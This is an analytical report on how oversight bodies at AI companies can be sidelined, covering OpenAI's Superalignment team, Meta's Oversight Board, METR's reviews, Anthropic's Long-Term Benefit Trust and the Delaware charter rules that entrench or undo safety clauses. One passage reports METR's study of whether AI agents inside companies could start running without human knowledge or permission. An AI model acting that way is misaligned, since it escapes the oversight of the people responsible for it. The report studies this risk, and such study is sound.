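| Outside reviewer | The company and the reviewer, by contract | Access to models, data and staff | Narrow the scope, redact the findings, let the contract lapse |

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. That was unusually specific for a safety promise, but it fixed the amount at the 2023 level, so if OpenAI's capacity later tripled, the promised share would fall below 7% of the total. The company also spread the promise over four years without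 giving a schedule, so it could give the team very little in any one year and say that the rest was still to come.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it had been promised, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI published no usage figures that could confirm or refute the report.

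OpenAI could refuse requests for the computing power it had promised without withdrawing the promise. Computing power always has other uses, such as training or running a product, so each refusal could look like ordinary scheduling. Employees were best placed to notice how the refusals added up, and Leike complained publicly only as he was leaving. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded another team, AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving too, and a team with no authority beyond its leader's influence is easy to close once the leader has gone.

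### Google's nine-day council

Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise on hard questions under the company's 2018 AI principles, but they had no power to block anything.

One member soon withdrew. Thousands of employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Critics also objected to the membership of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Google ended the council on 4 April, before it had met, and said it would start over.

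Google's own staff objected to the appointments, and the company found it easier to abolish the council than to defend or change its membership. Commercial pressure had little to do with the decision. Fixed terms would have made the council harder to end, but they would also have kept James on it, which the petitioners would have thought worse than having no council. The first appointments matter much more when members are firmly protected, and Google had apparently not checked its choices with the people most likely to object.

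### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta designed its Oversight Board to avoid most of these weaknesses. The board reviews Meta's decisions about whether to remove posts from its social networks. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust to fund the board, and it added $150 million in 2022. Trustees manage the money, so a Meta executive cannot cut the board's budget in the middle of a case. Members can serve up to three three-year terms. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for their votes.

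Meta must carry out its Oversight Board's ruling on a particular post within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations, but it may reject them.

The Oversight Board has used its independence. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension, and Facebook then set a term of two years. The board had more difficulty getting information from the company. It asked Facebook 46 questions in that case, and Facebook declined to answer seven of them at all. Later that year the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that cross-check, a program that gave prominent users special treatment, covered millions of accounts. Facebook had told the board that the program affected only a small number of decisions.

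In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech. It did not need the approval of its Oversight Board for either change. In April the board criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and called on the company to assess their effects on human rights. Meta had changed the policies that the board applies without altering the board's funding, membership or charter.

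The board still operates, and in January 2026 it took up its first case about a permanent account ban, which widened its work beyond single posts. By the board's own count, Meta has carried out about three quarters of the more than 300 recommendations it has received. That is a respectable record, although a company can accept many small recommendations and still make the largest decisions alone. The board's funding is also less secure than an irrevocable trust suggests. Meta can't take back what it has paid in, but the trust spends that money, and the board depends on Meta to pay in more.

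### Anthropic's officer and board committee

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's safety policy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, holds the post, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A founder is harder to ignore than an ordinary compliance manager, and probably harder to fire. But McCandlish is also checking work that he helps direct, at a company in which he has a large stake.

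Staff can provide some of the missing scrutiny. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with employees who have regular clearance, so an employee who notices a discrepancy between the private and public versions can report it through the anonymous channel. The company has not promised a minimum budget or staffing level for any of this.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its share sale that its board had set up a safety and risk committee. According to a Reuters story carried by KSL, the committee's two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, so its chief executive can't dismiss them as he could an employee. But a board can normally dissolve a committee it has created or give its work to another.

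Stock exchange rules protect some other committees more strongly. Nasdaq requires a listed company to have an audit committee of at least three independent directors, and a company that stops meeting this requirement risks losing its listing. Nasdaq has no such rule for safety committees. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better protected because it is supported by agreements with two states.

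Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review, but it had not used this authority when Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company arranged outside review of that report itself.

### How METR reviews Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses whether developers might lose control of advanced AI systems. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, though it accepts extensive free use of their models. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. An AI company therefore can't cut off METR's funding, but it can deny METR access.

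METR's access used to be informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had piloted some evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal arrangements or commitments of access. In early 2026 METR ran a larger pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examining whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

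The companies could not veto that report, but they could remove non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have left the pilot without the public being told. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* openly describes how this arrangement affected METR's conduct. Because METR needs good relations with companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Still, a reviewer that wants to be invited back may soften its report before the company asks for any changes.

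METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic, though. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence about overall risk. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which is some evidence that criticism alone doesn't end the relationship. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had good reason to want a credible reviewer.

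Anthropic gave the outside evaluator METR new access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for decisions that rest on information it can't publish, so it will let outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

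Other reviewers have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and reviewers in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, so METR probably bargained for its terms. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. That standard may be hard to apply to Accenture, another of its evaluators, which has had a commercial partnership with the company since 2025.

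### The November assessments

On 5 November 2026 METR published two reports on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The work had begun before the October arrangement and was separate from it. Over about 11 weeks, METR held about 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys. The agreed scope of the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information.

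METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. It also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

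METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR could respond only by disclosing what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that redacting them made METR's work harder to check.

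METR's other report shows more clearly what an outsider with access can do. METR could compare the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August with the private version. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

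The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also a doubling. The threshold uses an older baseline, so METR's figures don't translate exactly. Even so, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not on the team, interpreted the findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. The review may have hastened the declaration, though the company had already been preparing its own analysis.

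Outsiders who want to check METR's reasoning have only the redacted text. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, while broadly agreeing with METR's conclusions. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, arguing that a reason not to publish the report did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December. His committee had already heard that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access to AI models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. METR, too, sees Anthropic's data only because Anthropic agreed to show it, and no law would oblige the company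 to renew that agreement.

### What makes a body expensive to remove

Having its own budget protects a body from being gradually deprived of resources, as the Superalignment team seems to have been. Money in a trust works well for a body that mostly reads, deliberates and writes. It is not enough for a research team, which may need scarce chips that the company controls. A stronger version of OpenAI's promise would have reserved particular machines, or set a share of current capacity for each quarter and had someone outside the company confirm it.

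Fixed terms make it harder to punish members for their decisions. A minimum contract period and a long notice requirement can similarly protect outside reviewers. However, these protections may leave a company stuck with incompetent reviewers or a method that the technology has made outdated. Meta's rule, which lets trustees remove members for misconduct but not for their votes, deals with incompetence better than with outdated methods.

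The right to information is the hardest to put in writing, because a reviewer may not know which document to ask for. Facebook's account of its cross-check program misled the Oversight Board, even though the board had funding and its members had tenure. Access like an employee's helps because it lets reviewers such as METR's staff look for information themselves instead of sending questions, but the company still decides what they can't see.

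A right to publish probably adds the most protection for the effort involved, because it makes quiet interference risky. If the Superalignment team had been able to report its computing allocation every quarter, OpenAI would have faced questions long before Leike resigned. METR's right to disclose that redactions affected its findings provides similar protection. The deterrent is weaker if the company can end the arrangement before the reviewer publishes, as any participant in the early 2026 pilot could have done without announcing it. A contract could fix this by giving the reviewer the right to publish a final statement whenever the company cuts off its access.

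These protections don't expand a body's authority. Meta's board had most of them and still had no say over the policy changes of January 2025, and METR can publish an alarming finding about a model but can't delay its release. They also don't stop a company from changing reviewers. Anthropic has pledged under the White House Accord to work with outside evaluators, but it chooses which ones, so it could replace METR with a more lenient evaluator and still keep the pledge.

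## Corporate charters and share classes under Delaware law

How well a charter (certificate of incorporation) protects an oversight body depends on Delaware's voting rules and on whether the drafters blocked ways around those rules.

### How bylaws and certificates change

A safety rule is less secure in a corporation's bylaws than in its certificate of incorporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, stockholders can amend or repeal bylaws once the corporation has sold stock. The certificate can give directors this power too, but stockholders keep theirs. Directors with this power could therefore abolish a safety committee that exists only in the bylaws, and stockholders could abolish it even if every director objected. Drafters can avoid both problems by putting the committee in the certificate, which may contain anything bylaws may contain and which bylaws may not contradict.

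The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* lays down a longer procedure for the certificate:

1. The board adopts a resolution that sets out the new text and declares it advisable.
2. The board puts the amendment to a stockholders' meeting, with notice.
3. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it. Shares that nobody votes count, in effect, against the change.
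4. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class approves it too.
5. The company files the amendment with the state.

Stockholders cannot start the amendment process. Investors who own 90% of a company and want to delete a safety clause must persuade the directors to propose the deletion, or replace them with directors who will. The board can also reserve the right to abandon an amendment after stockholders approve it.

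The class vote applies even to shares that otherwise have no vote. If a class has the right to elect two directors, its holders can block an amendment that would reduce the number to one. But this vote protects only the rights attached to the shares. If a separate article of the certificate required outside testing before each release, deleting that article would not ordinarily trigger a class vote unless the certificate provided for one.

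For any corporate action, a company's certificate of incorporation can require a larger vote of the stock, of a particular class or of the directors than the law does. The Delaware Code requires the same higher vote to change that requirement, so stockholders with 51% of the vote cannot repeal a 75% requirement and then repeal the safety clause it protected.

Drafters can also make a clause depend on events outside the certificate, including a decision by another person or body, if the certificate clearly states how those events affect the clause. For example, a special class might gain a veto over releases once a named evaluator found that a model had passed a capability threshold. The company could run its business as usual until then, but someone would have to define the threshold and choose the evaluator.

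### Public benefit corporation status

A public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate. Its directors must balance that benefit against other interests, but the law is lenient about how they do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director meets this duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, provided it is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that carefully studied a model's dangers would probably meet this standard whether it then released the model or delayed it for a year.

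Stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, but members of the public cannot. In a private company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock. Once the company lists its shares on a national exchange, the threshold becomes 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. In this example, $2 million would be 0.0004% of the company. Listing therefore lets far more people sue, including investors who think the company has given too much weight to the public.

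Even a successful plaintiff may not obtain damages from the directors, because certificates commonly shield them except for serious faults such as disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest does not act disloyally or in bad faith merely by failing to balance the interests properly. Founders who want a stricter duty can write one into the certificate, though board candidates may be reluctant to accept it.

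Giving up PBC status used to be harder. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required a company to get the approval of two thirds of its outstanding stock to become a PBC or to stop being one. Stockholders who opposed becoming a PBC could also demand that the company buy them out at a price set by a court. Delaware removed these requirements in 2020, so a company can now make either change through an ordinary amendment by majority vote. This probably encouraged companies to try the form, but it also made the form less useful as a commitment.

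A company can drop PBC status without announcing it. Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC, and had quietly given up the status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change from Nevada records in August 2025. Publicity would have embarrassed Musk, who was suing OpenAI during this period for abandoning its nonprofit mission, but it cannot deter a change that outsiders do not notice for more than a year.

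Nevada law governed xAI's change, but a private Delaware company could give up PBC status just as quietly. Suppose one owner holds 60% of the votes. The directors approve an amendment that deletes the public benefit, the owner signs a written consent in place of a meeting, and the company files a short document with the state. The company must notify the other stockholders, but it need not tell its staff or issue a press release. It may not have to change its name either, because a PBC's name need not identify it as one. A listed company would have to publish the proposal before the vote, which would make secrecy much harder.

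Anyone can request a company's certificate from Delaware, but someone has to make the request. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained Anthropic's. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the versions and found that the company had reworded its public benefit. In 2021 the benefit was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", while later certificates, up to 2024, refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The newer wording may better suit a company worried about catastrophic risk, but both versions are too general for a director to use them to decide whether to release a particular model.

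Founders can make public benefit corporation (PBC) status more durable by restoring the two-thirds vote to give it up in their certificate, or by requiring a mission guardian's consent. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. The certificate can require it to report more often, publish the report and have an outsider certify its performance. If a company promised to publish a report every January, people would at least notice when one was missing.

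### Special shares as vetoes

A company can give a guardian a veto by issuing it special shares. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, different classes of stock may have full, limited or no voting power, along with other special rights. A single share with almost no financial value could carry the right to elect three of five directors and to veto changes to a safety clause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's nonprofit both rely on special share rights, though the terms differ.

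Selling ordinary shares doesn't weaken the guardian's veto, because its class votes separately, but issuing more shares of the guardian's own class can. For example, if the certificate authorizes 100 special shares, the guardian receives only one, and nothing else in the certificate prevents it, the directors could issue the other 99 to a friendly investor, who would then control the class vote. To avoid this, the certificate should authorize only one special share, and the company should issue it to the guardian. The certificate should also omit a common clause that lets the company's stockholders as a whole increase the number of authorized shares in a class without that class's separate approval.

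Many certificates also let the board create new series of preferred stock by resolution, with whatever voting rights it chooses. A board could use this power to create a guardian without a stockholder vote, but a later board could use it to give a block of votes to someone who wants to remove the guardian.

### Stockholder agreements and the Moelis case

Companies have also granted vetoes by contract. The day before its shares began trading, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his written consent for 18 kinds of action. These covered nearly everything important the board might do. A pension fund that owned shares sued.

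In *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Judge J. Travis Laster (2024) held that the consent requirements were invalid. Delaware law puts the board in charge of a corporation unless the statute or the certificate provides otherwise, and this agreement was neither. The company argued that all contracts limit a board, including loans and supply agreements. Laster answered that courts can tell a commercial contract from one that rearranges who governs the company. But the decision depended largely on the founder's choice of document, since Laster also noted that Moelis could have obtained most of what he wanted through the certificate, or through preferred stock that the board still had the power to issue.

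Delaware's legislature responded later in 2024 by adding section 122(18) to the Delaware Code's subchapter on corporate powers. A corporation may now contract with current or prospective stockholders to refrain from specified actions, or to obtain the consent of specified people or bodies before acting. The contract cannot override the certificate of incorporation or include terms that would be unlawful in one.

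The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision on 20 January 2026, without deciding whether the founder's vetoes had complied with the older law. The court reasoned that the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its certificate, so the agreement was at worst voidable, meaning valid until somebody successfully challenged it (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The pension fund had waited too long to do so, because it sued nine years after the company disclosed the agreement. A governance agreement can thus become safer from this kind of challenge after several years of being public without a successful challenge.

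The 2024 statute gives an AI developer a quick way to make a promise enforceable. The developer could agree with an investor not to release models above a stated capability without an outside panel's approval. The board could sign the agreement without a stockholder vote, and the investor could sue if the company broke it. But the company and the investor could normally cancel the contract together. A guardian that held a share and signed the agreement itself would therefore be a better counterparty than a fund hoping to profit from a launch.

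A contractual veto can also last long after the circumstances that justified it have changed. The founders of Goosehead Insurance and their fellow owners had vetoes over mergers, large share issues, changes to the certificate and other matters for as long as they owned 10% of the stock. They later sold enough shares to lose their majority but kept the vetoes. In 2022 the company made the founders' 30-year-old son its chief financial officer, and its publicly traded shares fell more than 21% in a day. A stockholder sued over the veto agreement.

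In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, Laster (2026) approved a settlement that narrowed some of the vetoes and added an exception to all of them. The board may act without the holders' consent if it reasonably determines that its legal duties require it to, ordinarily after giving the holders notice and a hearing. The holders can challenge that determination in court. A similar exception would make a safety veto less dangerous if its holder were incompetent, but it would also give a board under commercial pressure an argument for ignoring a competent holder.

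### Ways round an entrenched clause

If a certificate requires a vote of 75% of the stock to amend a safety clause but contains no other protection, the company could still escape the clause without amending it.

| Route | Stockholder vote needed by default | Drafting that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, and adopt a new certificate in the merger | Majority of outstanding stock | Apply the 75% vote to changes made "by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise" |
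| Sell substantially all assets to a new company | Majority of outstanding stock | Require 75% for the sale, and list the assets that matter, such as model weights |
| Move assets into a wholly owned subsidiary | None | Bind every subsidiary to the safety clause and restrict sales of subsidiary shares |
| Reincorporate in another state | Majority of outstanding stock | Name conversions to another state or legal form explicitly |
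| Issue new voting shares | None, up to the authorized number | Limit authorized shares and give the guardian a separate class vote |

Mergers are the most obvious gap. The Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter allows a merger agreement to replace the surviving company's entire certificate, so a company could lose its safety clause by merging with an empty subsidiary. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred stockholders faced a merger that would eliminate their special rights. The Delaware Supreme Court gave them a class vote because their certificate covered changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Without those words, a veto over amendments may not extend to mergers.

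Two kinds of merger that need no stockholder vote are less of a problem. A company can put itself under a new holding company without a vote, but the holding company must begin with essentially the same certificate. A buyer of a listed company can also avoid a vote by buying shares directly, but it must end up with at least the percentage that a vote would have required, so a 75% threshold for mergers applies there too.

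Asset transfers need more careful drafting. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter, stockholders vote only if a company sells all or substantially all of its assets. A developer that licensed its model weights to a new company but kept its offices, staff and chips could argue that this was not such a sale. A company can also pledge its assets to a lender without a vote, and the lender can seize them without one. A consent clause adopted since August 2023 does not cover such a seizure unless it expressly refers to one. This probably matters most for developers that borrow heavily against their chips.

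Reincorporation became easier in 2022, when Delaware replaced a requirement of unanimous stockholder approval with a majority vote. For companies founded before 1 August of that year, restrictions on mergers automatically also cover conversions. Newer companies that want the same coverage must write it into their certificates.

A company can dilute a blocking minority by issuing new shares, without amending the clause. Existing stockholders have no right to buy their proportion of a new issue unless the certificate grants one. If the company has already issued all its authorized shares, it must amend the certificate to authorize more, which by default takes a majority rather than 75%. Listed companies often need only more votes for the increase than against it. Since August 2026, the statute has specified that one common clause on share increases does not opt a company out of this easier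 rule, so a company that wants the stricter vote must require it expressly.

Nearly all these routes begin with the board, which must approve a merger, conversion, asset sale or share issue before any stockholder vote. A guardian that appoints most of the directors can therefore block routes that the drafters did not foresee, provided its appointees stay loyal to the mission.

### A vote count before and after a funding round

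A hypothetical AI developer has 100 million shares, each with one vote. Its certificate requires 75% of the outstanding shares to amend the safety clause, so a holder needs more than 25% to block a change alone. The company then sells 50 million new shares to one investor.

| Holder | Share of votes before | Blocks alone? | Share of votes after | Blocks alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 30% | Yes | 20% | No |
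| Largest early investor | 24% | No | 16% | No |
| Other early investors | 36% | If united | 24% | No |
| Staff | 10% | No | 6.7% | No |
| New investor | None | No | 33.3% | Yes |

The founders have lost their veto and the new investor has gained one, although nobody has amended the safety clause. A much smaller round of 20 million shares would also have ended the founders' veto, because it would have left them with exactly 25% and everyone else together with the 75% needed to amend the clause.

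After the larger round, an amendment needs 112.5 million votes. The investors have 110 million, so they need another 2.5 million, which is a quarter of the staff's shares. The founders can still block the change if holders of more than three-quarters of the staff's shares support them. But staff whose savings are in company stock may want the profitable launch as much as the investors do.

The amendment would also fail if the owners of 15 million other shares were too apathetic to vote, because the founders' opponents could then get at most 105 million votes. This protects the founders poorly, since an investor who badly wants the change can pay someone to find the missing voters.

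Giving the founders ten votes per share would preserve their veto, since they would have 81% of the votes before the round and 71% after it. But before the round, they could also delete the safety clause with their own votes if the board proposed the amendment. The extra votes would therefore help the commitment only while the founders still believed in it. A guardian with a separate class veto could block the change before and after the round, whatever happened to the founders' holdings.

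### Choosing directors and deciding about safety

A certificate of incorporation is well suited to settling who appoints directors. The right to fill three of five seats is easy to state, and a court can check whether the company has honored it. If the right belongs to a special class of shares, any amendment that would reduce it needs that class's consent. The right also gives the guardian influence over matters that the certificate's drafters could not have described in advance.

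Rules for how directors should decide about safety are much harder to write. A specific test could become outdated, and a 75% threshold would make it hard to replace, while a promise to act "responsibly" would give a court little to enforce.

Ben & Jerry's illustrates the limits of controlling board appointments. Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000 and agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors (Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). These directors had authority over the social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled operations and finances. The parties settled their conflicts privately for about two decades.

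In 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever suffered boycotts and divestment, and in 2022 it gave the licensee everything needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed investors and also defeated their own purpose. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes. One ice cream company is also weak evidence about AI developers. Still, the directors had kept the power to choose their successors for more than 20 years, and that power did not stop Unilever from transferring the rights they were trying to withhold. A guardian that appoints an AI company's directors would have a similar weakness if someone else could license the model weights.

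## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to choose most of the company's directors. It could therefore end up like the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who kept their seats while Unilever handed over the rights they were trying to withhold. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), Anthropic's certificate of incorporation offers some protection by requiring the company to notify the trustees before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. An older certificate gave them five calendar days to respond to a transfer of half or more of the voting power. Notice is weaker than a veto, however, because the trustees would have to act through the directors they had chosen to stop a transfer, in less than a week.

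### How the trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows, so its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of particular people. In an ordinary trust, the trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect their interests. The Trust's purpose mirrors Anthropic's own, and its trustees must use their powers so that the company combines profit with the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and with the interests of those its conduct affects.

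The trust has no beneficiaries to complain, so someone else must be able to hold the trustees to their purpose. As Morley and colleagues explain, the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough, the same parties the trustees are supposed to restrain. Stein-Perlman, who later obtained Anthropic's certificate, suspected a loophole that would let investors steer the trust. Someone independent of the company told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the trust's rules. This eased his worry but did not end it. Even if that is correct, investors have the right and the motive to sue trustees who go too far for the sake of safety, but little reason to sue trustees who are too timid.

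There are five voting trustees, and none may have a financial interest in Anthropic. A Delaware trust company also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow powers that keep the trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action
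- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

The trustees choose their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues say are meant to make the trustees reassess one another frequently. Short terms also make dissent easier to punish, because the other trustees can replace a dissenter when the term ends without having to show misconduct. Members of Meta's Oversight Board are more secure because they serve three-year terms.

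The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a set number of directors. The trustees can't stop a release or dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If they believed that Anthropic was about to release a model without adequate safeguards, they could urge the directors they had elected to vote for a delay, then remove any who refused and elect others. If the trust's directors formed a majority of the board, they could order the delay or replace the chief executive. This takes time and relies on directors who owe legal duties to the corporation and its stockholders and need not do what the trustees want.

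Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme events rather than intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. One example was ensuring that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. To do this, the trustees need to know what the company is planning. They may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but Anthropic may refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

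### From a committee on paper to a board majority

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its Series A investment round in 2021, so even the Series A investors knew that such a body was planned. The committee was not scheduled to elect a director until 2023, which left time for lawyers to look for weaknesses in the design. When its Series C round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its certificate to create the Class T shares. It also gave Series C and later investors their own board seat.

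The trust was to choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and then three. The last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. By November 2024, the company had raised $13.7 billion. Tying the trust's power to fundraising was clever, because a company under more pressure from investors has usually taken more of their money. But the eight months ran from the board's determination, so a reluctant board could have delayed the last stage by making that determination late.

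After Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, the remaining three trustees were slow to replace either of them. They were also slow to fill the board seat of a former director, Luke Muehlhauser.

By October 2026, the board had grown to seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them. As loops reported, the trust had elected Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the two members of the safety and risk committee, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the company's chief executive and president, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi.

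Because of this one vacancy, the directors elected by the trust were no longer a majority, holding only three of the six filled seats. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the board had split over a release between the trust's directors and the others, Amodei would have had the deciding vote. The trustees were responsible for losing the majority, because they took more than four months to replace Kreps.

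The same thing could happen again. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, stated that the trust's directors would make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. Authorized seats include empty ones, so the trust has a working majority only if it keeps its seats filled. A simple fix would have been to set a deadline for filling them, with a default candidate if the trustees missed it.

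### Changing the trust's rules

The trust's powers depend on the certificate, the contracts between the trust and the company, and the trust agreement, which governs the trustees. Important changes to any of these follow the same procedures. One is the stockholder override, which Anthropic calls a "failsafe" and which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders act without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues add that the trustees could agree on changes with the board only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, they need the stockholders' agreement. Without this time limit, the trustees and the directors they had appointed could have rewritten the trust's powers without the stockholders.

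The certificate that Stein-Perlman obtained in 2024 required both a special stockholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the board to change the trust's powers in that document. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so any two could block a change. Once the trust had elected three directors, its opponents would have needed the votes of at least two of them. If the same rule applied to a board of seven, a change would take six votes, including those of at least three of the trust's four directors. The trustees could also remove any director who wavered. But the two Amodeis could also have blocked a change that the trustees wanted.

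Stockholders could hardly override the trust by amending the certificate, because the trust's directors could refuse to propose the amendment. In the certificate of September 2026, loops found nothing that would let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent, along with supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops presumes that the trust agreement contains the override, and Stein-Perlman had come to a similar view two years earlier.

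That would make an override much harder for outsiders to detect. If stockholders used an override to change who appoints the trustees, the Class T share would still elect most of the board, but new people would cast its votes. The certificate, which anyone can request from Delaware, would not change.

In early October 2026, the trust agreement was still not public, and neither was a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party. The voting agreement, loops suggests, might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Both documents may be harmless, but Anthropic had been asking people to trust this arrangement for three years and could have published them with little downside.

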